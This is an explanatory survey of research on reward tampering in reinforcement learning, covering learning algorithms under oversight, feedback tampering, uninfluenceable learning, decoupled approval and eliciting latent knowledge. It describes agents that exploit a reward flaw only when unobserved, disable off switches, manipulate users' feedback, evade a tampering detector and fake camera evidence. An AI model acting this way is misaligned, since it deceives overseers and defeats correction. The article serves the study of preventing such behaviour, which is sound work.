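Most reinforcement learning algorithms make no explicit assumption about the agent's later choices, so it isn't obvious which would produce a TI-considering agent. The 2019 paper suggested that this might depend on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it learns the value of a different policy, such as the best one. Sarsa, which is on-policy, might naturally be TI-considering, while Q-learning, which is off-policy, might naturally be TI-ignoring.

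Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions are sometimes changed by someone or something else, such as a car whose supervisor takes the wheel. The reward function stays fixed in their experiments, but the question is closely related, because a new reward function matters to a current-RF agent through its effect on the agent's later actions. A learning algorithm that ignores changes to its later actions should therefore also ignore a change of reward function, provided the designer has it score the future by the present reward function.

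The algorithms estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state s′, but they calculate the value of s′ differently.

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action in s′, whether or not the agent will take that action.
- Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if a supervisor then overrides it.
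- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out.

Evolution strategies, a fourth method, don't estimate the value of single actions. They try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody changed the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa, where it converges, allows for changes at later steps but ignores any change to the current action. Reward maximisation over whole policies, the objective of evolution strategies, accounts for both. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the changes, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict its behaviour. The behaviour depends on whose next action the algorithm uses in its estimate. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and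 action and try each one infinitely often, so they don't extend directly to neural networks.

One experiment is a small game about oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in each. But before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. The final column gives the average undiscounted reward per episode, calculated from these rules.

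| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average a reward of 1.8. All 100 training runs produced the policies in the table. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly trigger the supervisor's check, while Empirical Sarsa anticipates the check and avoids it. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

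Two gridworlds reproduce the trade-off between accepting correction and avoiding accidents. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Ignoring changes to later actions is desirable when a supervisor makes them but harmful when whisky causes them, and none of the algorithms treated the two cases differently.

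These results don't show that Q-learning prevents reward function tampering. An ordinary Q-learner learns from whatever reward it receives, so if tampering increases that reward, it will learn to value tampering. To avoid this, it would also need to judge the future by the present reward function, as the agent with two value functions did.

The designer can sometimes make the distinction that the algorithms miss. If the whisky gridworld records the move the agent tried to make and treats the stumble that follows as part of the environment, Q-learning will learn that drinking leads to bad outcomes and avoid the bottle. The designer can still record the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's action, which Q-learning ignores. This requires deciding in advance which changes are corrections and which are accidents. It also works only when the change depends on what the agent would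 do in its current state. The supervisor in the oversight game responds to what the policy would do in a different state, and Langlois and Everitt note that such an intervention can't be described as part of the environment's dynamics.

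## Steering the feedback that trains the reward function

Many tasks are too complicated for anyone to write a good reward function in advance. A common alternative is online reward modelling, in which users give an agent feedback while it works, for example by choosing the better of two attempts. A program called a reward model turns all the feedback so far into a reward function:

Θ^R_t = RM(D_1, …, D_t),

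where D_t is the feedback at time t. If the agent starts gaming the function, users can rate the new behaviour badly, and the next version of the function won't reward it. But the agent's actions also affect what feedback it gets, so an agent that maximises reward may have a reason to steer that feedback.

Everitt and Hutter imagine a system that runs a city and learns what residents want through a website. It discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon it approves everything it does, including submitting those approvals. In another example, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot learns to press it by banging its head against a wall. In a subtler case, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so before asking its user what to collect, it says that people who ask for rocks will be very comfortable in the afterlife.

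### An input that changes the function

Feedback is information, like a camera image, but it changes how the reward function will score later situations, whereas an image normally affects only the reward for the situation it shows. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter classified feedback tampering as a third kind of reward tampering. In the final version of their paper, from 2021, they dropped the category and counted such cases as reward function tampering.

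The merger follows from the final version's general definition, under which an agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking any intended-RF condition. Such a condition can be that only residents submit preferences, just as it can be that only staff edit the program. The city's system ends up with a reward function the residents didn't choose whether it rewrites the reward model or sends it a million false preferences.

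The broader category includes problems that need different repairs. An engineer who inspects a reward model trained on many false preferences will find code that learned correctly from bad data. Restoring the code from a backup won't help if it then trains on the same data. She has to find and remove the false preferences, much as she would remove a photograph from a camera lens.

The remedies also differ in how well they work. A TI-considering agent, which plans for changes to its reward function, protects its present function, so it blocks feedback even when the function is supposed to keep learning. Everitt and Hutter describe a board on which an expert, who gives correct feedback, and a fool, who is happy with anything, both chase the agent. The TI-considering agent runs from both. Once either catches it, it runs only from the other.

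A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function would never change, so it neither avoids people who might change it nor seeks out the expert. Its eventual goal therefore depends on whom it happens to meet. For this reason, Everitt and Hutter say designers should make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

Uninfluenceable learning is meant to give the agent an interest in feedback without giving it an interest in any particular answer. The designer sets up the learning so that the agent's actions can't shift which reward function it expects to learn. Everitt and Hutter describe two forms, direct and counterfactual. (In 2019 they used "uninfluenceable" only for the direct form.)

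In direct learning, the agent's reward is R(S_t; Θ^R_*), the reward given by the intended function. The agent never observes this number, even at the end of an episode, and feedback is only evidence about it. The agent weighs the evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ^R_* | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | Θ^R_*) · P(Θ^R_*).

The second-to-last factor, the likelihood, is how probable this feedback would be if a given candidate were the intended function. The last factor, the prior, is how probable that candidate was before the feedback.

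Feedback can now affect the agent's reward only by informing its later actions, so the agent has no motive to influence feedback except to make it more informative. This requires versions of the three assumptions behind current-RF optimisation, including that nobody else responds to the feedback. The same conclusion follows from probability theory, because a Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. If it is 50% sure that its user wants diamonds, its expected future confidence is 50% under every plan. If it knows that the fool gives everyone the same answer, it learns nothing by asking him.

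Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the counterfactual form with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour can write its own function and put it there. If the agent is instead told to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

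Everitt and Hutter replace "if nobody had switched it on" with "if it had followed a fixed safe policy", written π^safe. This might be a policy trained to modest competence in an isolated simulation. To evaluate a plan, the agent

- predicts the states the plan would lead to,
- uses what it knows about its users to predict the feedback they would have given if it had followed π^safe,
- runs the reward model on that hypothetical feedback, and
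- scores the predicted states with the resulting function.

Suppose the expert is on the left half of a board, the fool is on the right, and π^safe never leaves the left half. Even if the agent has met the fool many times, it optimises the reward function that the expert's feedback alone would have produced.

### The expert and the fool in numbers

An appendix to the 2019 paper gives a small example. The user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and in this case wants diamonds. The episode has three steps. At the first, the expert has just told the agent "diamond". The agent then acts twice. Each time, it can take a rock, which always succeeds; look for a diamond, which succeeds with probability 0.25; or ask the expert or the fool. The fool always says "rock". The standard agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it collects the object named in the latest feedback.

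Looking for a diamond twice is worth 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to all the agents, because the only feedback is the expert's correct answer. Asking the fool and then taking a rock is worth 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 to the standard agent, because "rock" is then the latest feedback.

| Agent | Scores objects by | Look for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then take a rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The latest feedback at each step | 0.5 | 1 |
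| TI-ignoring | The feedback it has when it plans | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direct learning | What the user probably wants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | The feedback π^safe would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard agent's gain from asking the fool grows with the length of the episode. Over ten steps, looking for diamonds is worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, while one question to the fool followed by eight rocks is worth 8.

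The zeros for the last two agents depend on the designer's choices. The counterfactual agent would also approve of rocks if its safe policy included a visit to the fool. The direct learner needs a likelihood under which the fool's answer is equally probable whatever the user wants. Suppose the designer instead specified that every answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, whoever gives it. After hearing "diamond" from the expert, the agent is 90% sure that the user wants diamonds. In a long episode it may be worth checking again, and the agent has no reason to ask the expert rather than the fool. If it asks the fool and hears "rock", its confidence falls back to 50%. It then estimates that taking a rock is worth 0.5 per step and looking for a diamond only 0.125, so it collects rocks.

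### Where each form is weak

The designer has to specify the likelihood, because the agent can't correct a bad one from experience. It never observes the intended function, so it can't check which answers were right. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the likelihood comes from assuming that users act more or less rationally to get what they want. But a user whom the agent has deceived may not. An agent with the wrong likelihood can also become so confident in the wrong function that it disregards further corrections. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent ignore the effects of changes to its likelihood, as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function, so that it at least wouldn't resist a repair to the likelihood.

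The counterfactual agent partly avoids this problem. It can learn from experience how its users respond to different situations and apply this to the situations π^safe would have produced, provided people would respond the same way there. However, the agent treats real feedback only as evidence about hypothetical feedback, so it will ignore its users if it fails to connect the two.

Even an agent that makes the connection perfectly may ignore some useful corrections. For example, owners might add a penalty for breakages after their robot breaks a vase. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing beside them all day, it would not have broken the vase and they would not have added the penalty, so the function it optimises doesn't include the penalty. Online feedback is valuable largely because it responds to what the agent actually does, and the counterfactual form loses some of that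 value.

Both forms also leave the agent with a motive to get information. This is usually good, since the agent will want its users to remain able to give feedback and may repair a broken connection to them. But Everitt and Hutter point out that it might interrogate a user by force. It would want a truthful answer quickly, whatever that answer was. Both forms can also require a lot of computation, because the agent has to reason about many possible reward functions or about a whole alternative course of events.

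### Rigging the lesson

Armstrong and colleagues study the same problem without assuming a separate feedback channel. In their running example, a child learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Banking gives 10 units of reward to someone who wants to be a banker, and medicine gives 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. A reward maximiser will ask the mother, even if doing so reduces the reward by 1 under both functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent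 chooses a policy certain to score worse than an available alternative on every function it might learn.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate the learning process when its choices leave the expected reward function unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It has a 50% chance of each reward function whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

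Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, calling a process uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine which reward function is right (or how probable each one is) and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals such a fact. If they answer independently, each equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her would make the child certain of banking and asking him would make the child certain of medicine, so no fact about that world can settle the question.

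The two properties are closer than the chess example suggests. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This is only partly reassuring about unriggable processes, because it also means that an uninfluenceable process can base the reward function on the wrong facts and lead the chess player to lose on purpose.

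Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father stood one square from the agent and the mother stood two squares away. Each turn reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. A standard agent accepted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. If it had asked neither, it scored a career by the average of the two reward functions. A counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother, which the researchers counted as correct.

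| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

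In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to walk over and hear her answer before it counts. In the second, the agent avoids asking because it knows the answer will be unfavourable. The counterfactual agent has neither problem, though the comparison favours that agent by treating its standard as the correct one.

The two formalisms are closely related. Everitt and Hutter split what the agent observes into states, which the reward function scores, and feedback, which determines the function. Armstrong and colleagues use a single history and a rule that assigns reward functions to it. Their "environment" includes the user's preferences, which Everitt and Hutter represent separately as Θ^R_*. Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as akin to a motive for feedback tampering, and say that both the direct and the counterfactual form are uninfluenceable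 by their definition. Their formalism can also describe the parents who disagree, where it isn't obvious that there is an intended function to discover.

They acknowledge a serious practical difficulty. Designers turned to online feedback because they couldn't specify everything in advance. But a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one has to be worked out rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

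### Feedback made of blocks

Uninfluenceable learners need explicit beliefs about their users, which are hard to build into an ordinary neural network. In 2020, a group at DeepMind that included Everitt tried a simpler method on agents without such beliefs. They first needed an environment in which agents could tamper, because in most simulations the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect.

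*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) replaces that channel with objects in a 3D world. A register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. The supervisor communicates by moving a block, and the agent reads the number from the blocks' positions. The agent can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

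In Kumar and colleagues' formal model, the agent sends a query k at each step, and the supervisor replies with true feedback δ(s, k), where s is the current state. The agent receives only c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where s′ is the next state and c is a corruption function. This extends the model in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* from rewards to feedback of any kind. Kumar and colleagues can measure the difference between true and observed feedback exactly, but they say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the register working.

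In these experiments, feedback trains the agent's policy directly, without a separate reward model. Moving a block is therefore more like overwriting a reward in memory than misleading a user, although the designers also meant the registers to represent human supervisors.

### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this environment to test two changes to ordinary training. One is that the supervisor gives approval instead of reward. Approval rates an action with its long-term consequences already taken into account. The agent can then choose the action with the highest approval without planning ahead, so it has no reason to set up future opportunities to tamper.

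A short-sighted agent will still tamper if a single action is enough. Suppose working earns an approval of 1 and pushing a block earns 0, but pushing also adds 10 to the number the agent reads next. An ordinary approval agent reads 1 after working and 10 after pushing, so it learns to push.

With decoupling, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and requests feedback on the other, and it learns only about the action it asked about. If the agent pushes half the time, its pushes add 5 on average to the rating of whichever action it asks about. Working then gets an average rating of 6 and pushing gets 5, so working keeps its true advantage of 1.

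For policy gradients, a standard way of training a network to choose actions, the general argument takes one line. The algorithm changes the network's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(k | s), which makes action k more likely, in proportion to the feedback. If corruption adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the query, the expected change is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

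The last factor is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the corruption drops out. The final term splits into a product only because the agent draws the two actions independently.

In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if observed and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

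| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone accounts for most of the improvement. The ordinary approval agents collected apples until their route took them near a register, then picked it up. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, it lowered the rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from the registers and presumably disturbed them by accident. The figures average only two training runs per agent, but tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except for the standard agents.

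The tampering detector was a neural network that penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was more than 50% confident. When tested on a standard agent trained separately, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on the supervisor recognising tampering, so the agent has no detector to learn to evade.

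The method depends on the supervisor knowing the long-term value of each action. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network already trained on the true rewards, which a real designer wouldn't have. The proof also covers only corruption that shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues begin their paper with the example of a personal assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy. If the assistant makes the user more generous with all ratings equally, the effect cancels out. If it persuades the user to prefer tasks that are easy to automate, the ratings of those tasks rise relative to others, and decoupling doesn't remove the assistant's gain.

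## Rewarding the agent for what it believes or for its whole record

Everitt and Hutter's two remedies for RF-input tampering give the reward function more than the camera's latest picture. It receives either the agent's whole record of observations and actions or the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. A robot that judges the future by its present scoring program gains nothing by editing that program. The same approach applied to the camera would have the robot judge future floors by the pictures its present, uncovered camera would take of them, so it would gain nothing by taping the lens. Everitt and Hutter didn't propose this, because a designer can give the agent a copy of a program but not of the relation between an office and its pictures.

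### Checking the record

A history-based reward function has the form

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t; Θ^R_t).

Everitt and Hutter argue that some reward function of this kind avoids the tampering problem whenever a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same next action given the same record, reliably does the task. The designer can write a reward function that compares each action in the record with the one the policy specifies at that point. The reward is 1 per step while every action matches, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. The agent then gets the most reward by following the policy, which does the task.

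On the board with fake diamonds, the policy is to step up, step right and then stop. An agent that heads for the tile with the fakes departs from this policy at once and earns no further reward, however many diamonds appear in its view. The reward therefore doesn't need to depend on the diamonds. This argument requires a deterministic policy, because if the policy chooses at random among several actions, we can't tell from a record whether the agent departed from it.

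The proof gives a designer little practical help, because to write this function she must already have a policy that does the task, and it would be easier to install that policy directly. People use reinforcement learning when they can recognise a finished task but don't know the best way to do it. A policy that reliably does the task may not even exist, for example if the robot has to find scraps that land in random places and its camera is broken from the start.

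A more useful function would detect tampering in the record. This is easy on the small board, where the function could use the agent's starting square and moves to count its visits to the tile with the fakes, then subtract the fakes from the diamonds in view. In an office, the record might contain thousands of motor commands, and the function would have to identify which of them put a photograph over the lens. It would need a model of the robot, the room and the camera to do this. An agent that plans ahead has to learn such a model anyway, so the reward function could use that model.

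### Hibbard's dogs

Bill Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* in response to the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent program its own observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it by his mental model of them rather than by what he currently sees. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

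Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. From its record h of actions and observations, it infers the most probable program q that could have produced those observations. The program has hidden internal states, and z stands for one possible history of them. The utility of the record is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Each possible course of hidden events counts in proportion to its probability. The record has to include actions so that the agent can learn that some of them prevent it from observing the world.

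In one of Hibbard's examples, a hidden variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value, true or false, at random. The agent observes the variable and earns a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable's value. It can predict the variable on three steps out of four and guesses right half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its observations with any value. But utility depends on the hidden variable, so overwriting the observations earns nothing and would make the agent lose track of the variable, lowering its average to 0.5.

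Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer places extra value on observing, so it would neither gain nor lose by falsifying its view of the environment. He also acknowledges that his two examples don't prove the result for any broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent only guesses at a variable it can't change. They show that the agent has a reason to keep observing, but they don't include a task it could do or fake.

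### What the agent believes about the fakes

The gridworld with fake diamonds includes such a task. Everitt and Hutter adapt Hibbard's idea by using the agent's belief state B_t, a summary of the record that contains everything the agent needs to predict its future observations:

P(O_{t+1}, …, O_m | O_1, A_1, …, O_t, π) = P(O_{t+1}, …, O_m | B_t, π).

The belief state might be a list of probabilities for each object's possible positions, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is R(B_t; Θ^R). Suppose the function returns the expected number of real diamonds in the goal area, and the agent considers the faking plan.

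- It would visit the special tile four times. Its model predicts that each visit will add a picture of a diamond to its view and leave the real diamond where it is.
- It would then walk to the goal area, where its model predicts a view of four diamonds.
- It works out what it would believe on seeing that view. Having added four pictures itself, it would expect to see four diamonds over an empty goal area, so the view is no evidence of real ones.
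- Its estimate of the number of real diamonds there stays at 0, and so does the reward.

In a twenty-step episode, the faking plan was worth 24 when the reward function counted diamonds in the view, but it is now worth 0. The honest plan is still worth 18, so the agent pushes the diamond.

This works only if the belief state tracks the real diamond. Training a model to predict observations encourages this only if the diamond's position sometimes affects what the agent sees. On this board it does, because the agent's view is clear at the start, and adding a fifth fake clears it again. A model that had lost track of the real diamond would then predict the wrong view. But if a robot sweeps scraps under a rug that nobody ever lifts, training doesn't encourage the model to represent them, and a reward function based on the model's beliefs can't count them.

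A designer can partly make up for this. Everitt and Hutter note that the function can withhold reward until it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the robot a reason to lift the rug. The method fails if no possible observation would reveal whether the task is complete. A belief state can't contain more information than the record it summarises, so a history-based function could capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of the belief state is that the agent has already interpreted the record.

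### When the predictive model changes

A reward function that reads belief states depends on how the agent's predictive model encodes them. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another lists the states in the opposite order and represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the designer wants state 1 and has written a function that returns the first number, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 with the first model and 0.1 with the second for the same belief.

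| What the agent believes | First model | Reward | Second model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of state 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 90% sure of state 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

An agent that switches from the first model to the second will start working towards state 2, although nothing in the world has changed. Tampering might cause the switch, but so could ordinary training, which can change how a neural network encodes what it has already learned.

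An agent that plans for such changes may want to preserve its present model, even against training that would improve its predictions. It could also accept the new model if someone adjusted the reward function to match. According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no motive to influence it. This holds if the reward function is fixed, the model is private, and the agent also plans as if its later actions would not use the new model as evidence about the world. But after an update, this agent will pursue whatever the old reward function rewards when it reads the new encoding. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter suggested training the reward function on the agent's internal states and letting the two develop together.

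In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that an agent that judges plans by its present model can still adopt a better one. The agent chooses plans by their expected utility, but it chooses its model by how well each candidate explains the record of the past. A model that predicts more reward therefore has no advantage unless it also explains that record better.

### The experience machine

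If reward depends on what an agent believes, the agent might find it easier to change its belief than to change the world. Everitt and Hutter call this belief tampering and compare it with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can choose to plug into a device and believe that life is perfect. A robot with access to its own memory might delete the memory of taping its lens and then sincerely believe that the floor is clean.

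Their reply is that the agent chooses its plan by what it now believes about the future. Imagine that the fake-diamond board also had a switch that would make the agent certain, at some later time k, that there were four diamonds in the goal area. A designer could have the agent maximise either of two quantities:

- E_now[diamonds at time k], the number the agent now expects to be there, or
- E_now[E_k[diamonds at time k]], the number it now expects that it will then believe to be there.

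For a plan that flips the switch and leaves the diamond alone, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 4, so an agent that maximises the first has no reason to flip the switch. The two quantities are always equal for plans that leave memory and reasoning intact, because a Bayesian agent's present estimate is the average of the estimates it expects to have later. A designer who tested an agent only on such plans couldn't tell which quantity it was maximising.

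A causal influence diagram supports the same conclusion. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter added a node I_t for the information in the agent's memory at time t. The only path from I_2 to the next reward runs through the agent's action A_2, so the agent's only motive for changing its memory is to make it more informative. The diagram covers many but not all kinds of belief tampering, since an agent might also damage the reasoning it applies to its memories.

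The reply works less well for a reward function that takes in belief states and does more than compute an expected number. Suppose the cleaning robot is 60% sure that the floor is clean, and the function gives a reward of 1 if its confidence is at least 50%. If the robot doesn't look, it gets 1. If it looks, it has a 60% chance of seeing a clean floor and getting 1, and a 40% chance of seeing a scrap and getting 0 until it has cleaned up, so its expected reward for that step is 0.6. The robot might therefore cover its lens to avoid seeing a scrap, even though its memory and predictive model work correctly.

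A threshold of 95% would reverse this motive, because the robot would get nothing until it had looked. But once it was 96% sure, another look would lower its expected reward from 1 to 0.96. If the reward equaled the robot's confidence, looking alone would leave its expected reward at 0.6, but the robot would still have a reason to look because it might find a scrap and remove it.

Rewarding changes in belief creates a further problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that a series of small updates can then earn more than one large update that reveals strictly more. Suppose an agent is undecided between two possible worlds, and its reward at each step is the total change in its two probabilities. Learning the answer at once moves each probability by 0.5, for a reward of 1. If the agent instead gets clues that each move both probabilities by 0.25, two clues also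 earn 1, but half the time they cancel out and leave it undecided. A third clue in those cases raises the average reward to 1.25, although the agent may still not know the answer.

Keeping the sign of each change avoids this. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) tracks a task with a small automaton that has a success state and a failure state. The reward at each step is the increase in the agent's probability of success minus the increase in its probability of failure. Increases and decreases cancel, so the total reward for an episode depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end. An agent that maximised expected reward would still benefit from corrupting its final belief if it could.

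Everitt and Hutter also limit their reply to agents that plan with a model, and say that the question may be subtler for other agents. If a robot learned by trial and error and its belief state determined its reward, it might stumble on a way to corrupt its memory, receive a high reward and learn to do it again, because nothing in that process compares its belief with the actual state of the floor.

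### Plans that exploit a bad model

Judging plans by present beliefs also works only if those beliefs are accurate. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported in 2018 that a policy trained inside a learned model of the world may exploit the model's errors, earning a high predicted reward but failing in the real environment.

Everitt and Hutter reply that this involves a different agent. They treat the world model and the policy optimiser together as the agent, and argue that this combined system has no motive to deceive itself, though the optimiser alone may well have a motive to find plans that the model overrates. They expect the resulting failures to be fairly harmless, since an agent that acts on a false model usually achieves little.

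If we treat the whole system as the agent, we can answer the objection that the agent is deceiving itself, but the system may still do the wrong thing. Suppose the model evaluates a thousand plans and misjudges only one, giving a worthless plan a value of 24 when the best of the others is correctly valued at 18. A search through all thousand will choose the worthless plan. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to choose a plan that the model overvalues.

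The agent can correct most errors in its model by acting on a plan and seeing it fail. Errors about the camera are harder to correct this way. If the model hasn't learned that the tile produces only pictures, the agent may visit it believing that it makes real diamonds, and what the agent sees will seem to confirm this. The agent will have falsified its input without any motive to. On this board, it can discover the mistake when a fifth fake clears its view, but an agent in an office may never get such a chance.

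### Finding the diamond

So far, the reward function has read off the number of diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area. In practice, the designer must write or train that function without knowing how a learned model will represent diamonds. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that she write specifications, which might include text, images and sounds, and that the agent match them to structures in its model once it has learned one. For example, the utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

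A wrong match would be worse, because a function that attached reward to beliefs about pictures of diamonds, instead of beliefs about diamonds, would bring back the motive to fake the pictures. Everitt and Hutter pointed out in 2019 that an agent will probably represent its camera's state along with the rest of the world, perhaps with no clear boundary between them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* rules out this mismatch by definition, since its utility functions depend only on an "inner state" that no delusion affects. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that he considered his own functions different in spirit. His agent has to find the relevant state in a model it has learned.

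In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this difficulty the central problem for their organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system searches through sequences of actions, and a trained predictor shows what the vault's camera would record after each one. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

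If the predictor predicts that the picture will make the camera show a diamond, its internal state must represent the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that uses this internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. A belief-based reward function would need much the same component. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

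To show how this could fail, they imagine that the predictor and the people organise their knowledge differently. The people think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor only represents what is at each position (x, y, z). An honest reporter, the "direct translator", would search the positions for the diamond and check which human category its location falls into. Another reporter, the "human simulator", would work out what a person who watched the video would conclude, and give that answer.

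The two reporters give identical answers wherever people can tell what happened, so correct labels for those cases fit both equally well. Labelling mistakes favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If the people who label 1,000 training cases are fooled in five of them, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995. If the reward function uses a human simulator, it rewards whatever would convince someone watching the camera feed. The agent gains by taping a photograph over the lens, just as it did when the reward function received only the camera image.

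Installing more cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera. They were looking for a training method that would work even in the worst case. By the end of 2022, they hoped to have made significant progress towards one or to understand clearly why the problem is hard.

### Reading hidden knowledge in 2025 and 2026

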